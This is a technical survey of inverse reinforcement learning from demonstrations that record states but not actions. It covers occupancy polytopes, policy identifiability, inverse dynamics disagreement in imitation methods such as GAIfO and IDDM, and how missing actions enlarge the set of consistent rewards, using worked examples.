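# Inferring rewards from demonstrations that record states but not actions

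## Occupancy measures, rewards and records without actions

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each step of an agent's behaviour, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of an expert's behaviour and infers a reward that the expert could be pursuing. Ng and Russell formally stated the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers use it when a reward is hard to write down but good behaviour is easy to demonstrate, as with driving a car. If the environment changes so that copying the expert's moves no longer works, an engineer can optimise the inferred reward again to find new behaviour.

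Most of the theory assumes that the record includes both the expert's states and actions, but the actions are often missing. A video of someone cooking shows the positions of the hands but not the muscle commands, and motion capture records joint positions but not the forces behind them. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) points out that methods that need actions cannot use the vast number of online videos of people performing tasks. Current robot learning often combines records with and without actions. For example, *ELA* (2026) trains on a large set of images without actions, possibly of humans, and a smaller set that includes the robot's own commands.

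Sometimes the actions are available but do not transfer to the learner because the expert has a different body. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot with a low speed limit imitating a fast one. It adds that even two robots of the same make come to behave differently through mechanical faults, a weak battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. Leaving out the actions solves only part of the problem, since the slower robot may be unable to reproduce some of the recorded movements. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) addresses this limitation. There may also be no demonstrator. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) lets a designer specify how often the agent should be in each state, for instance with a bell curve centred on a goal.

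### The Markov decision process and a running example

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the dynamics P(s'|s,a), which are the probabilities of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A distribution μ(s) gives the probability of starting in each state, and a reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The return J(π) of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

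A process with three states, 0, 1 and 2, illustrates most of what goes wrong when actions are missing. The agent starts in state 0, where actions a and b both lead to state 1 and action c leads to state 2. States 1 and 2 each have a single action, which returns the agent to state 0. The discount factor is 1/2. A record of the states visited does not show whether the agent took a or b to reach state 1.

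Since states 1 and 2 offer no choice, a policy here consists of three probabilities, π(a|0), π(b|0) and π(c|0). The probability of going to state 1 is p = π(a|0) + π(b|0).

### Occupancies and the polytope they form

An occupancy condenses endless behaviour into a finite list of numbers. Give time step t the weight (1−γ)γᵗ, so that the weights over all steps add up to 1. The state-action occupancy of a policy is the total weight of the steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a:

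d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Equivalently, if the process stopped with probability 1−γ after every step, d(s,a) would be the chance that the last step was "in s, taking a". Summing over actions gives the state occupancy, the discounted share of time spent in each state:

ρ(s) = Σₐ d(s,a)

Bringing in the dynamics gives the transition occupancy, the discounted frequency of each pair of state and next state:

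x(s,s') = Σₐ d(s,a) P(s'|s,a)

Authors differ on whether to include the factor 1−γ. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, leave it out, so their occupancies count expected discounted visits and sum to 1/(1−γ). Burnwal and colleagues keep it. The choice makes no substantive difference, but in the running example it changes the occupancies by a factor of two.

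With γ = 1/2 the weights of steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The agent is in state 0 at every even step, and those weights sum to 2/3. The remaining 1/3 falls on the odd steps, in state 1 with probability p and in state 2 otherwise. So

ρ = (2/3, p/3, (1−p)/3).

The transition occupancy is x(0,1) = 2p/3, x(0,2) = 2(1−p)/3, x(1,0) = p/3 and x(2,0) = (1−p)/3. The state-action occupancy is finer because it splits state 0's occupancy of 2/3 into 2π(a|0)/3, 2π(b|0)/3 and 2π(c|0)/3, which distinguishes a from b.

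Not every list of non-negative numbers that sums to 1 is the occupancy of some policy. The dynamics impose the Bellman flow constraints, one equation for each state s:

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a') d(s',a'), with the last sum over all s' and a'

The left side is the share of time in s. On the right, the agent is in s either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else one step later, and that extra step costs a factor γ. Syed and colleagues prove that these equations, together with d(s,a) ≥ 0, are exactly the right conditions: every solution is the occupancy of a stationary policy, and every stationary policy yields a solution. One recovers the policy by division, π(a|s) = d(s,a)/ρ(s). (In a state that the policy never reaches, this is zero over zero, and the occupancy leaves the behaviour there open.)

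Because the constraints are linear, their solutions form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional body with flat faces. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this result to Kallenberg's work of 1994. In the running example, the occupancy polytope is a triangle whose corners are the occupancies of the policies "always a", "always b" and "always c", and the occupancy of every other policy lies between them. If the driver tosses a coin once, at the start, and then takes either a forever or c forever, the resulting occupancy is the midpoint of two corners. A driver who tosses the coin again on each visit to the depot has the same occupancy. Syed and colleagues use this equivalence to turn any such mixture of policies into an ordinary stationary policy with the same return.

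### Return as an inner product, and the inverse problem

Occupancies earn their place because they make the return linear. The return is the sum over time of γᵗ times the expected reward at time t. Grouping the terms by state and action instead of by time gives

(1−γ) J(π) = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), with the sum over all s and a,

a relation that *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) states in this normalised form. If one lists the rewards and the occupancy as two vectors, the right side is their inner product. Finding the best policy is then a linear programme, in which one pushes as far as possible in the direction r without leaving the polytope.

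The same regrouping works for simpler rewards. For a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the normalised return is Σ ρ(s) r(s), and for a transition reward r(s,s') it is Σ x(s,s') r(s,s'). In the running example, a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere gives a normalised return of p/3.

Inverse reinforcement learning fixes the occupancy and asks about the direction. Let d_E be the expert's occupancy. A reward is consistent with an optimal expert if no other point of the polytope scores higher:

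Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a) ≥ Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) for every d in the polytope

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the solutions as the cone of all directions in which d_E is a furthest point of the polytope. If the expert in the running example always takes a, and the record includes the actions, comparing the corner "always a" with the other two corners gives the conditions r(0,a) ≥ r(0,b) and 2r(0,a) + r(1) ≥ 2r(0,c) + r(2), where r(1) and r(2) are the rewards for the single actions in states 1 and 2.

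The set of rewards that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal is very large even when the record includes actions. It contains the all-zero reward, under which any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this the degeneracy of the problem. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which fixes the scale but still allows a uniform reward, under which any behaviour is also optimal.

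To check a candidate reward one need not compare the expert with every rival policy. By linear-programming duality it is enough to find one function v of states such that

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every s and a, and (1−γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) = Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a).

The inequalities make v an upper bound on what any policy can earn, and the equation means the expert attains it. If the expert always takes a and the reward is 1 in state 1, then v = (2/3, 4/3, 1/3) satisfies the inequalities and the equation. Both sides of the equation equal 1/3.

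### Two models of the expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. The simplest is that the expert maximises J exactly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that such an expert typically uses a single action in each state, and that this choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the driver in the running example always goes to state 1 when r(1) is greater than r(2), however small the difference, and never does when r(1) is less than r(2). When the two are equal, every p is optimal. The assumption also does not determine how the driver divides trips between a and b, which earn the same.

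The entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step it collects r(s,a) plus λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Its best policy is the softmax

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ), with the sum over all actions a',

where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') is the value of taking a and then continuing optimally, and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ) is the value of being in s, with the bonus included. Every action has some probability, and better actions have more. As λ grows the choice flattens towards uniform, and as λ shrinks to zero the expert becomes exactly optimal. Adding a constant to the reward changes nothing.

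When the reward is again 1 in state 1, actions a and b lead to a state worth 1 more than the one c leads to. The discount factor is 1/2, so Q(0,a) and Q(0,b) exceed Q(0,c) by 1/2. With λ = 1, the expert takes a and b with probability 0.38 each and c with probability 0.23, so p is about 0.77. With λ = 0.1, p is above 0.99. As λ grows, p falls toward 2/3, because the expert's choices become nearly uniform and two of the three actions lead to state 1.

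In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest one reason the entropy bonus is plausible for people, which is that someone with limited attention may prefer a slower direct train to a faster route that depends on making connections. They also list a third common model, Boltzmann rationality. It applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal values, without a bonus for later randomness. In the running example, it matches the entropy-regularised expert if both use the same λ, because every route leads back to the same choice at state 0. None of these models fits people closely, and Skalse and Abate note observable differences between human data and data generated under such assumptions.

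### State-only data and state-only rewards

"State-only" can describe either the data or the reward. State-only data are demonstrations that record states, singly or in successive pairs, but no actions. A state-only reward is a function r(s) of the current state, whatever data it was learned from. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which can learn a state-only reward but learns it from trajectories that include the expert's actions. Ni and colleagues contrast AIRL with their own method, which also learns a reward on states but needs only the expert's states.

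| Method | What the expert's record must contain | What the learned reward or cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL (Fu and colleagues) | states, actions and next states | the state, in its state-only version |
| f-IRL (Ni and colleagues) | states | the state |
| GAIfO (Torabi and colleagues) | pairs of successive states | the pair of successive states |

Records without actions are often paired with rewards on states because of how the reward is inferred. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that, for an entropy-regularised expert, inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of finding, among all occupancies in the polytope that equal d_E in every entry, the one whose policy is most random. The inferred reward consists of the Lagrange multipliers on those equations, one for each state and action. Without actions in the record, one can match only the state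 occupancy ρ or the transition occupancy x. Matching ρ gives one multiplier for each state, and so a reward on states, while matching x gives a reward on transitions.

Cao and colleagues observe that counting recovers both the policy and the dynamics from a long enough record of states and actions. The policy is the share of visits to s in which the expert took a, and the dynamics are the share of those visits after which s' followed. A record of states alone allows neither count, but it still determines the expert's return under any reward r(s), and a record of successive pairs of states does the same for any r(s,s'). Torabi and colleagues point out that the expert's side of the comparison cannot be computed for a reward on actions. If the driver in the running example earns 1 for each trip along road a, the normalised return is 2π(a|0)/3, but a log of customers fixes only p, the sum of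 π(a|0) and π(b|0).

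## Which policies leave the same record of states

Recorded actions determine the expert's policy in every state the expert visits, but a record of states alone gives only the state occupancy ρ or the transition occupancy x, and several policies can share either one. The number of policies that share one depends on the dynamics and on whether the record keeps successive states together.

### Dropping the actions is a projection

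The transition occupancy x is a linear function of the state-action occupancy d. This function maps the polytope of state-action occupancies onto another polytope, often of lower dimension. All the state-action occupancies that map to the same x leave the same record of states. They form a slice through the original polytope, and every mixture of two occupancies in the slice is also in the slice.

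In the running example, x depends only on p, the probability of going to state 1, so the shadow of the triangle is a line segment from p = 0 to p = 1. The slice for a given p is a line across the triangle, parallel to the side that joins "always a" and "always b". It is that whole side at p = 1 and gets shorter as p falls. At p = 0 it is the single corner "always c", so only a driver who always takes c can leave that record.

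A longer log does not narrow the slice of policies that leave the same record of states. Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, infer a policy from a sequence of states, given the dynamics. They start from a prior that treats all actions alike (a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over lists of probabilities) and alternate between two steps. The first samples the missing action at each time, with probability proportional to P(s'|s,a) π(a|s). The second redraws the policy from the prior, updated with the sampled actions. In the running example, this procedure would estimate p more precisely as the log grew, but the share of a among the trips to state 1 would keep its prior distribution, since no observation bears on it.

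The method needs the dynamics as an input because, as Šošić and colleagues point out, one could otherwise explain any observed transition by adjusting them, and one would learn little about the policy from the record.

### Single states and pairs of states

Pairs of successive states carry more information than single states. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in each of three states arranged in a ring, and its two actions move it one place clockwise or anticlockwise. If it always moves clockwise, or always anticlockwise, it is equally likely to be in any of the states at every step, so both policies have ρ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). But their transitions differ, since moving clockwise gives x(0,1) = x(1,2) = x(2,0) = 1/3 and moving anticlockwise gives x(1,0) = x(2,1) = x(0,2) = 1/3.

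The flow constraints determine which other policies share this ρ. The agent reaches state 0 clockwise from state 2 or anticlockwise from state 1. These arrivals add up to ρ(0) only if the agent moves clockwise with the same probability in states 1 and 2, and the same reasoning applies to the other states. So the slice consists of all policies that move clockwise with the same probability q in every state. A record of pairs removes the ambiguity because x(0,1) = q/3, which determines q.

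The ambiguity is complete only because the starting state is uniformly distributed. If the agent always starts in state 0 and γ = 1/2, moving clockwise gives ρ = (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and moving anticlockwise gives (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), because discounting gives earlier steps more weight. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in practice, the occupancies of states 1 and 2 differ by only about 0.003, so detecting the direction would take a long record.

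Burnwal and colleagues use motion around a circle to make the same point, and Torabi and colleagues warn that matching the state distribution may fail on cyclic tasks. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) argues instead that comparing state distributions is enough to train an optimal policy, because d(s,a) = π(a|s) ρ(s). The equation does not support this, since fixing ρ does not determine π, as the ring example shows.

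The problem is milder when the state includes velocities, as it usually does in robot simulators, because velocity shows the direction of motion. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compares GAIfO, the adversarial method that matches pairs of states, with a version that matches single states. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, matching pairs gave a return of 3,955 and matching single states gave 2,897. On a hopping robot, both versions returned about 1,022, far below the expert's 3,646.

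If the expert's policy is stationary, longer sequences of states give no more information than pairs of consecutive states. The states then form a Markov chain with transition probabilities x(s,s')/ρ(s), which determine the probability of every longer sequence.

### Counting the policies that fit a record of pairs

The size of the slice for transition data follows from a short calculation at each visited state s. The record gives the probability m(s') = x(s,s')/ρ(s) of each next state. A policy fits if

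Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) = m(s') for every s'.

One can solve these equations separately for each state, because any policy that satisfies them at every visited state produces the same Markov chain of states and so the same x. Statisticians call m a mixture, with the action probabilities as its weights. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices* (Hu and Xin, 2019) uses the same equation in economics, where the hidden action is, for example, how hard a governor works.

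Let Pₛ be the matrix whose rows are P(·|s,a), one for each action. Suppose policies π and π' give the same transition probabilities from s, and let δ(a) = π'(a|s) − π(a|s). Then Σₐ δ(a) P(s'|s,a) = 0 for every s'. The solutions δ form a space whose dimension is the number of actions minus the rank of Pₛ. Each row of Pₛ sums to 1, so summing the equations over s' gives Σₐ δ(a) = 0. The new probabilities therefore add up to 1 without a separate constraint.

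The remaining restriction is that no probability may become negative. If π uses every action, one can move a little way in any of the directions δ without breaking it. The slice at s then has dimension

(number of actions) − rank(Pₛ),

and the dimension of the whole slice is the sum over visited states. At state 0 of the running example the rows are (0,1,0) for a, (0,1,0) for b and (0,0,1) for c. The rank is 2, and 3 − 2 = 1 is the dimension of the line across the triangle.

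When the rows are linearly independent, the slice is a single point, so the record determines the policy. *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions* credits Yakowitz and Spragins (1968) with the general result that a family of distributions has unique mixture weights if and only if it is linearly independent.

Independence is a stronger requirement than each action having a different effect. Suppose a state offers the actions "left", "right" and "toss a coin and go left or right". All three rows differ, but the third is the average of the other two, so the rank is 2. An expert who always tosses the coin leaves the same record as one who chooses left or right with equal probability. The rank cannot exceed the number of reachable next states, so if a state has more actions than that, the record cannot fully determine the policy of an expert who uses every action there.

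Independence is also weaker than being able to identify the action from a single transition. If "left" moves the expert left nine times in ten and right otherwise, and "right" does the reverse, no single step is enough to tell which action was chosen. The rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are still independent, so an expert who moves left half the time must be choosing the two actions equally often.

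All of this assumes the dynamics are known. When they are unknown, one can still recover both the dynamics and the choice probabilities if the choice probabilities vary while the dynamics stay fixed. Hu and Xin use variation over time, and *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses differences between demonstrators.

### The cost of matching transitions instead of actions

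The slice shows which policies match a record perfectly. Learning algorithms rarely achieve a perfect match, and Yang and colleagues describe the gap exactly for imperfect ones. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(u‖v) = Σ u log(u/v), which is zero only when the two are equal. Methods that use actions minimize KL(d‖d_E), and methods that use only pairs of states minimize KL(x‖x_E), where x_E is the expert's transition occupancy.

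The link between them is the inverse dynamics, the probability of each action given the states before and after it:

I(a|s,s') = P(s'|s,a) π(a|s) / Σ P(s'|s,a') π(a'|s), with the sum over all actions a'.

The inverse dynamics depend on the policy as well as the dynamics. In the running example, the inverse dynamics for a transition from state 0 to state 1 are π(a|0)/p for action a and π(b|0)/p for action b.

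The identity takes two steps to prove. Let z(s,a,s') = d(s,a) P(s'|s,a) be the discounted frequency of each triple of state, action and next state, and z_E the same for the expert. If the learner and the expert share the same dynamics, P cancels in the ratio z/z_E, which leaves d/d_E. Hence KL(z‖z_E) = KL(d‖d_E). One can also write z as x(s,s') I(a|s,s'), which gives log(z/z_E) = log(x/x_E) + log(I/I_E). Averaging this over z, and using the first step on the left, yields

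KL(d‖d_E) = KL(x‖x_E) + Σ x(s,s') KL(I(·|s,s')‖I_E(·|s,s')), with the sum over all s and s'.

Yang and colleagues call the last term the inverse dynamics disagreement. It is never negative, so matching actions also matches transitions, but the converse can fail. For example, if the expert takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the learner takes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, both have p = 0.8, so KL(x‖x_E) = 0. Given a move to state 1, the probabilities of a and b are (3/4, 1/4) for the expert and (1/4, 3/4) for the learner. The inverse dynamics disagreement is 0.29, which is all of KL(d‖d_E).

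If only one action can produce each transition, the inverse dynamics put probability 1 on that action under any policy. The disagreement is then zero, so matching transitions is equivalent to matching actions. Yang and colleagues state this as a corollary for dynamics that are "injective" in the action.

GAIfO and GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method for records with actions, normally use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. With that divergence, the identity holds up to an error that vanishes as the transition occupancies approach each other.

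### Reducing the disagreement by adding entropy

A learner cannot compute the disagreement, because it does not know the expert's inverse dynamics. Yang and colleagues therefore bound it. Suppose the learner already matches the expert's transitions. By the identity, the disagreement equals KL(d‖d_E), which is

−H(d) − Σ d(s,a) log d_E(s,a),

where H(d) = −Σ d log d is the entropy of the learner's occupancy. The second term involves the unknown expert. Replacing it with the largest value it can take for any learner gives a constant C, and so

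disagreement ≤ C − H(d).

Making the learner's behaviour more random lowers the bound.

The constant can be very large. If the expert never takes some action in a state that a learner could reach, d_E is zero for that action in that state, the logarithm is infinite and the bound gives no limit. This happens, for example, when the expert always takes road a. The bound can be loose even for an expert who uses every action. With the expert above (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2), a learner that divides its trips to state 1 evenly between a and b has a disagreement of 0.08, while the bound is 0.74.

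On the slice, once the learner matches x, its ρ is fixed, and only the randomness of its choices among actions with the same effect can still vary. Maximising the entropy divides those choices evenly, so a and b each get p/2. This even split is right for an entropy-regularised expert whose reward depends only on states, since a and b then have the same value. It is a guess when the expert prefers one road for a reason the record does not show.

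Yang and colleagues' algorithm, IDDM, is based on the bound and adds two entropy terms to GAIfO's objective. In each round the learner acts in the environment, and a classifier is trained to distinguish the learner's transitions from the expert's. The learner then updates its policy to produce transitions that the classifier labels as the expert's. It gets one bonus for choosing actions randomly and another for spreading its visits over many states. The second bonus requires an estimate of the entropy of ρ. For this, Yang and colleagues use the mutual information between the current state and the pair of next state and action, which a neural network can estimate.

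This estimate is exact only if the next state and the action together determine the previous state. Deterministic dynamics do not guarantee this, although Yang and colleagues say they do. In the running example, states 1 and 2 each have a single action, which leads to state 0. If those two actions have the same name, the action and the arrival at 0 do not show which state the driver came from. The mutual information is then smaller than the entropy of ρ, but increasing it still raises a lower bound on that entropy.

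Yang and colleagues first tested IDDM on a small grid in which an agent walks to a target. Reaching the target gives a reward of 100 and each ordinary move gives −1. They then added duplicate moves with a reward of −5 each, so that 2, 4 or 11 actions led to each neighbouring cell. The learners never saw the reward.

| Actions per move | GAIL (sees actions) | GAIfO | IDDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
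| 2 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 69 | 28.3 | 49.0 |

With one action per move the three methods agree, as the corollary predicts, and GAIfO falls further behind GAIL as the duplicates multiply. IDDM's advantage over GAIfO is harder to explain. A record without actions cannot show which duplicate has the smallest penalty, so a learner that chooses evenly among them should lose an average of 3 per move with two choices, 4 with four and 4.6 with eleven. The returns in the first row suggest a path of about 13 moves, so choosing evenly would give returns of about 61, 48 and 40. GAIfO is near or below these figures, and IDDM is above them by between one and two times the reported spread. The entropy argument does not explain this surplus, which may come from luck or some asymmetry in the implementation.

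The larger tests used simulated robots, with 50,000 recorded transitions for each of the tasks below.

| Task | GAIfO | IDDM | GAIL (sees actions) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

All the methods in the table came close to the expert on two easier tasks, balancing a pole and a single pendulum. IDDM matched GAIL on the double pendulum and Hopper. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it closed about 60 percent of the gap between GAIfO and GAIL.

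These gains do not show that IDDM reduced the disagreement. Yang and colleagues also ran IDDM on HalfCheetah with the bonus for spreading visits but without the bonus for random actions. It earned 4,883, which is 928 more than GAIfO. Restoring the bonus for random actions added between 460 and 640, depending on its weight. More than half of the improvement thus came from the bonus for spreading visits, which cannot affect the disagreement once the transitions match, because ρ is then fixed. That bonus probably helped the learner explore and so match the transitions.

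### Robots in which a transition determines the action

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, dispute that the disagreement matters for robots. Their argument rests on the Euler–Lagrange equation, which describes how a robot moves when its motors apply torques:

M(q) q̈ + C(q,q̇) q̇ + G(q) = u

Here q is the vector of the robot's coordinates, such as its joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their velocities and accelerations. M(q) is the inertia matrix, the C term accounts for the forces due to rotation, and G(q) accounts for gravity. The state is the pair (q, q̇), and the action is the vector of torques u.

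Suppose two torques u₀ and u₁ both take the robot from the same state to the same next state. Robots update their actions many times a second, so the acceleration hardly changes within a step of length Δ, and the new velocity is about q̇ + Δ q̈. Both torques must therefore cause roughly the same acceleration, and subtracting their equations of motion gives M(q)⁻¹(u₀ − u₁) ≈ 0. The inertia matrix M(q) is invertible, so u₀ ≈ u₁. Each feasible transition therefore has essentially one action, and the disagreement nearly vanishes whatever the policies are.

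Cheng and colleagues require a unique action for each transition, as do Yang and colleagues. They present their condition as weaker because they think Yang and colleagues require a one-to-one match between actions and transitions. Their new result is that a large class of robots satisfies the condition.

Their experiments compared GAIL and GAIfO on seven simulated robots, with five runs each and either 20 or 100 recorded trajectories of 1,000 steps. GAIfO had the higher average return on six of the seven, but every difference was smaller than the reported error. The averages for GAIfO and GAIL were 3,252 and 3,230 on Hopper, 3,382 and 3,270 on HalfCheetah, and 4,897 and 4,765 on Humanoid, a robot with 17 motors. On HalfCheetah, both methods reached only about two thirds of the expert's 4,993.

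On Hopper, GAIL earned almost the same reward in both studies, but GAIfO earned three times as much in Cheng and colleagues' study as in the other. They attribute earlier gaps between the methods to implementation. When they stopped normalising the inputs of the policy and value networks, both methods did much worse, and a large gap opened between them on a walking robot. Stabilising the classifier with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply its output can change, improved both. When they ran other researchers' code on HalfCheetah with spectral normalisation, the two methods again did about equally well.

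This explanation fits the results on Hopper and HalfCheetah better than inverse dynamics disagreement does, since the physics was essentially the same in both studies. It is unclear whether the explanation also applies to Ant, where Yang and colleagues found their largest gap, because Cheng and colleagues did not test Ant. On the grid, however, duplicate moves violate the condition by design, and the gap is what the identity predicts.

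### Redundant actuators, saturated motors and noise

The proof assumes that different actions produce different torques u. This assumption still holds when a robot has fewer motors than coordinates. A walking robot's trunk has no motor, so the corresponding entries of u are zero, but different motor commands still produce different values in the other entries. The assumption fails when there are more actuators than joints. An elbow has muscles that bend it and muscles that straighten it, and a bending torque of 5 against a straightening torque of 3 moves it exactly as 10 against 8 does. Yang and colleagues give the example of robotic hands, in which countless combinations of forces cause the same change of pose. For such systems the slice has a positive dimension, and how hard opposing muscles worked against each other cannot be determined from a record of motion. The same problem applies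 to copying human movement, which Cheng and colleagues offer as a reason to do without actions.

Saturated motors have a similar effect. If a motor delivers a torque of at most 1, the commands 1.2 and 3 cause the same motion. An expert whose commands cluster around 3 and a learner whose commands cluster around 1.5 can then have identical transitions but a large disagreement in their commands. This disagreement matters if the true reward penalises large commands, as rewards for simulated robots often do, but not if the reward depends only on the motion.

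The equation also omits contact forces. A robot that pushes against a rigid wall stays still whether it pushes gently or hard, so an observer cannot infer the torque from the transition.

Cheng and colleagues extend their result to noisy robots. If the noise is small, only a narrow range of actions could have caused a given transition. If the policy is also smooth, it gives nearly equal probability to every action in that range, so the policy approximately cancels out of the inverse dynamics, leaving only the shared dynamics. They ran experiments only on deterministic simulators, so they did not test this extension.

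The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the randomness of the policies. Let the next state equal the action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₙ, and let the expert and the learner choose actions from Gaussian distributions with different means and the same standard deviation σ. The divergence between their transitions is then σ²/(σ² + σₙ²) times the divergence between their actions, and the disagreement is the difference between the two divergences. The disagreement is about 1 percent of the divergence between actions when σₙ is a tenth of σ, half when the two are equal, and almost all of it when the policies are nearly deterministic. Experts in robot experiments are often deterministic, as those of Cheng and colleagues were.

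Noise of this kind still leaves only one policy that fits the record, because the average next state reveals the average action. The noise makes errors in the learner's actions harder to detect from transitions, but a longer record can compensate. No amount of data can distinguish actions that lead to the same next state, as happens with redundant muscles or commands beyond a motor's limit.

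## How much larger the consistent set is when rewards may depend on actions

A record of states fits every occupancy in a slice of the polytope, and each of those occupancies has its own set of consistent rewards. Leaving out the actions therefore enlarges the set of rewards that could explain the record, by an amount that depends on the model of the expert. The reward here is r(s,a), one number for each state and action. In the running example, these numbers are r(0,a), r(0,b), r(0,c), r(1) and r(2).

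### The union for an exactly optimal expert

If the demonstrations record actions, a reward is consistent when the expert's occupancy d_E maximizes return over the polytope. Without actions, d_E could be any point in the slice, so a reward is consistent when at least one point in the slice maximizes return over the polytope. The consistent set is therefore the union of the sets of rewards consistent with each point in the slice.

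Suppose the log shows that the driver always goes to state 1, so p = 1. The slice is the side of the triangle from "always a" to "always b". With γ = 1/2, "always a" is optimal when r(0,a) ≥ r(0,b) and r(0,a) + r(1)/2 ≥ r(0,c) + r(2)/2, and "always b" is optimal under the same conditions with a and b exchanged. A driver who mixes the two roads is optimal only if both roads are, so the mixtures add no rewards. A reward belongs to the union if the better of the two roads is at least as good as c:

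max(r(0,a), r(0,b)) + r(1)/2 ≥ r(0,c) + r(2)/2.

Mixtures add no rewards to the consistent set in other environments either. The return is linear in the occupancy, so if a mixture attains the maximum, every occupancy in the mixture does too. It is therefore enough to take the union over the finitely many corners of the slice.

Amin and Singh (2016) use a definition of the same form in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the record includes actions, but only in the states that the expert visited. They count a reward as consistent if some policy that agrees with the record is optimal for it. The missing actions do no harm when the record covers every state the expert can reach, because all the policies that agree with it then have the same occupancy, and the union is a single convex set. When the record has no actions at all, the slice usually contains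 several occupancies, and the union of their reward sets is not convex.

### Why the union is not convex

Let r(1) = r(2) = 0 and write the rewards for a, b and c as a triple. The union contains (1, 0, 0.6), because a beats c, and (0, 1, 0.6), because b beats c. It does not contain their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), because under those rewards the driver should take c.

The smallest convex set containing the union is the whole five-dimensional space of rewards, so replacing the union with it rules out no rewards unless we also bound them. For any reward, adding a large enough number t to r(0,a) and subtracting t from r(0,b) gives a reward in the union, because a then has a very high reward in state 0. Subtracting t from r(0,a) and adding it to r(0,b) also gives a reward in the union, and the original reward is the midpoint of the two.

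The missing actions matter even if the environment never changes. Suppose the true reward for actions a, b and c is (0, 1, 0.6), and an algorithm returns (1, 0, 0.6), which fits the record equally well. The learner then always takes a and produces the same record as the expert, but it earns nothing. The expert earns a normalised return of 2/3, and taking c would have earned 0.4. If the record had shown the expert taking b, any consistent reward without ties would have led the learner to b.

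### Twice the probability, or much more

When p = 1, the set of consistent rewards is five-dimensional whether or not the record includes actions, so we have to compare the two sets by probability. Under any continuous prior over rewards that treats a and b alike, the sets for "always a" and "always b" are equally probable, and they overlap only where r(0,a) = r(0,b), which has probability zero. Their union, which is the consistent set when actions are not recorded, therefore has exactly twice the probability of the set from a record that shows the driver always taking a. If the five rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.32.

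The ratio multiplies over states. If a deterministic expert visits n states and has k interchangeable actions at each, the consistent set is a union of kⁿ equally probable pieces. In the grid that Yang and colleagues used, a path of about 13 moves with two interchangeable copies of each move gives 2¹³ = 8,192 pieces. Recording the actions would narrow these to one.

This can happen even when the record includes no transitions that several actions share. In the ring of three states with a uniform start, a uniform record of single states doesn't show which way the agent moves. The union then contains both the rewards that favour clockwise motion and those that favour anticlockwise motion, and under a prior that treats the two directions alike it again has twice the probability. A record of pairs of successive states from the clockwise agent would remove the anticlockwise half.

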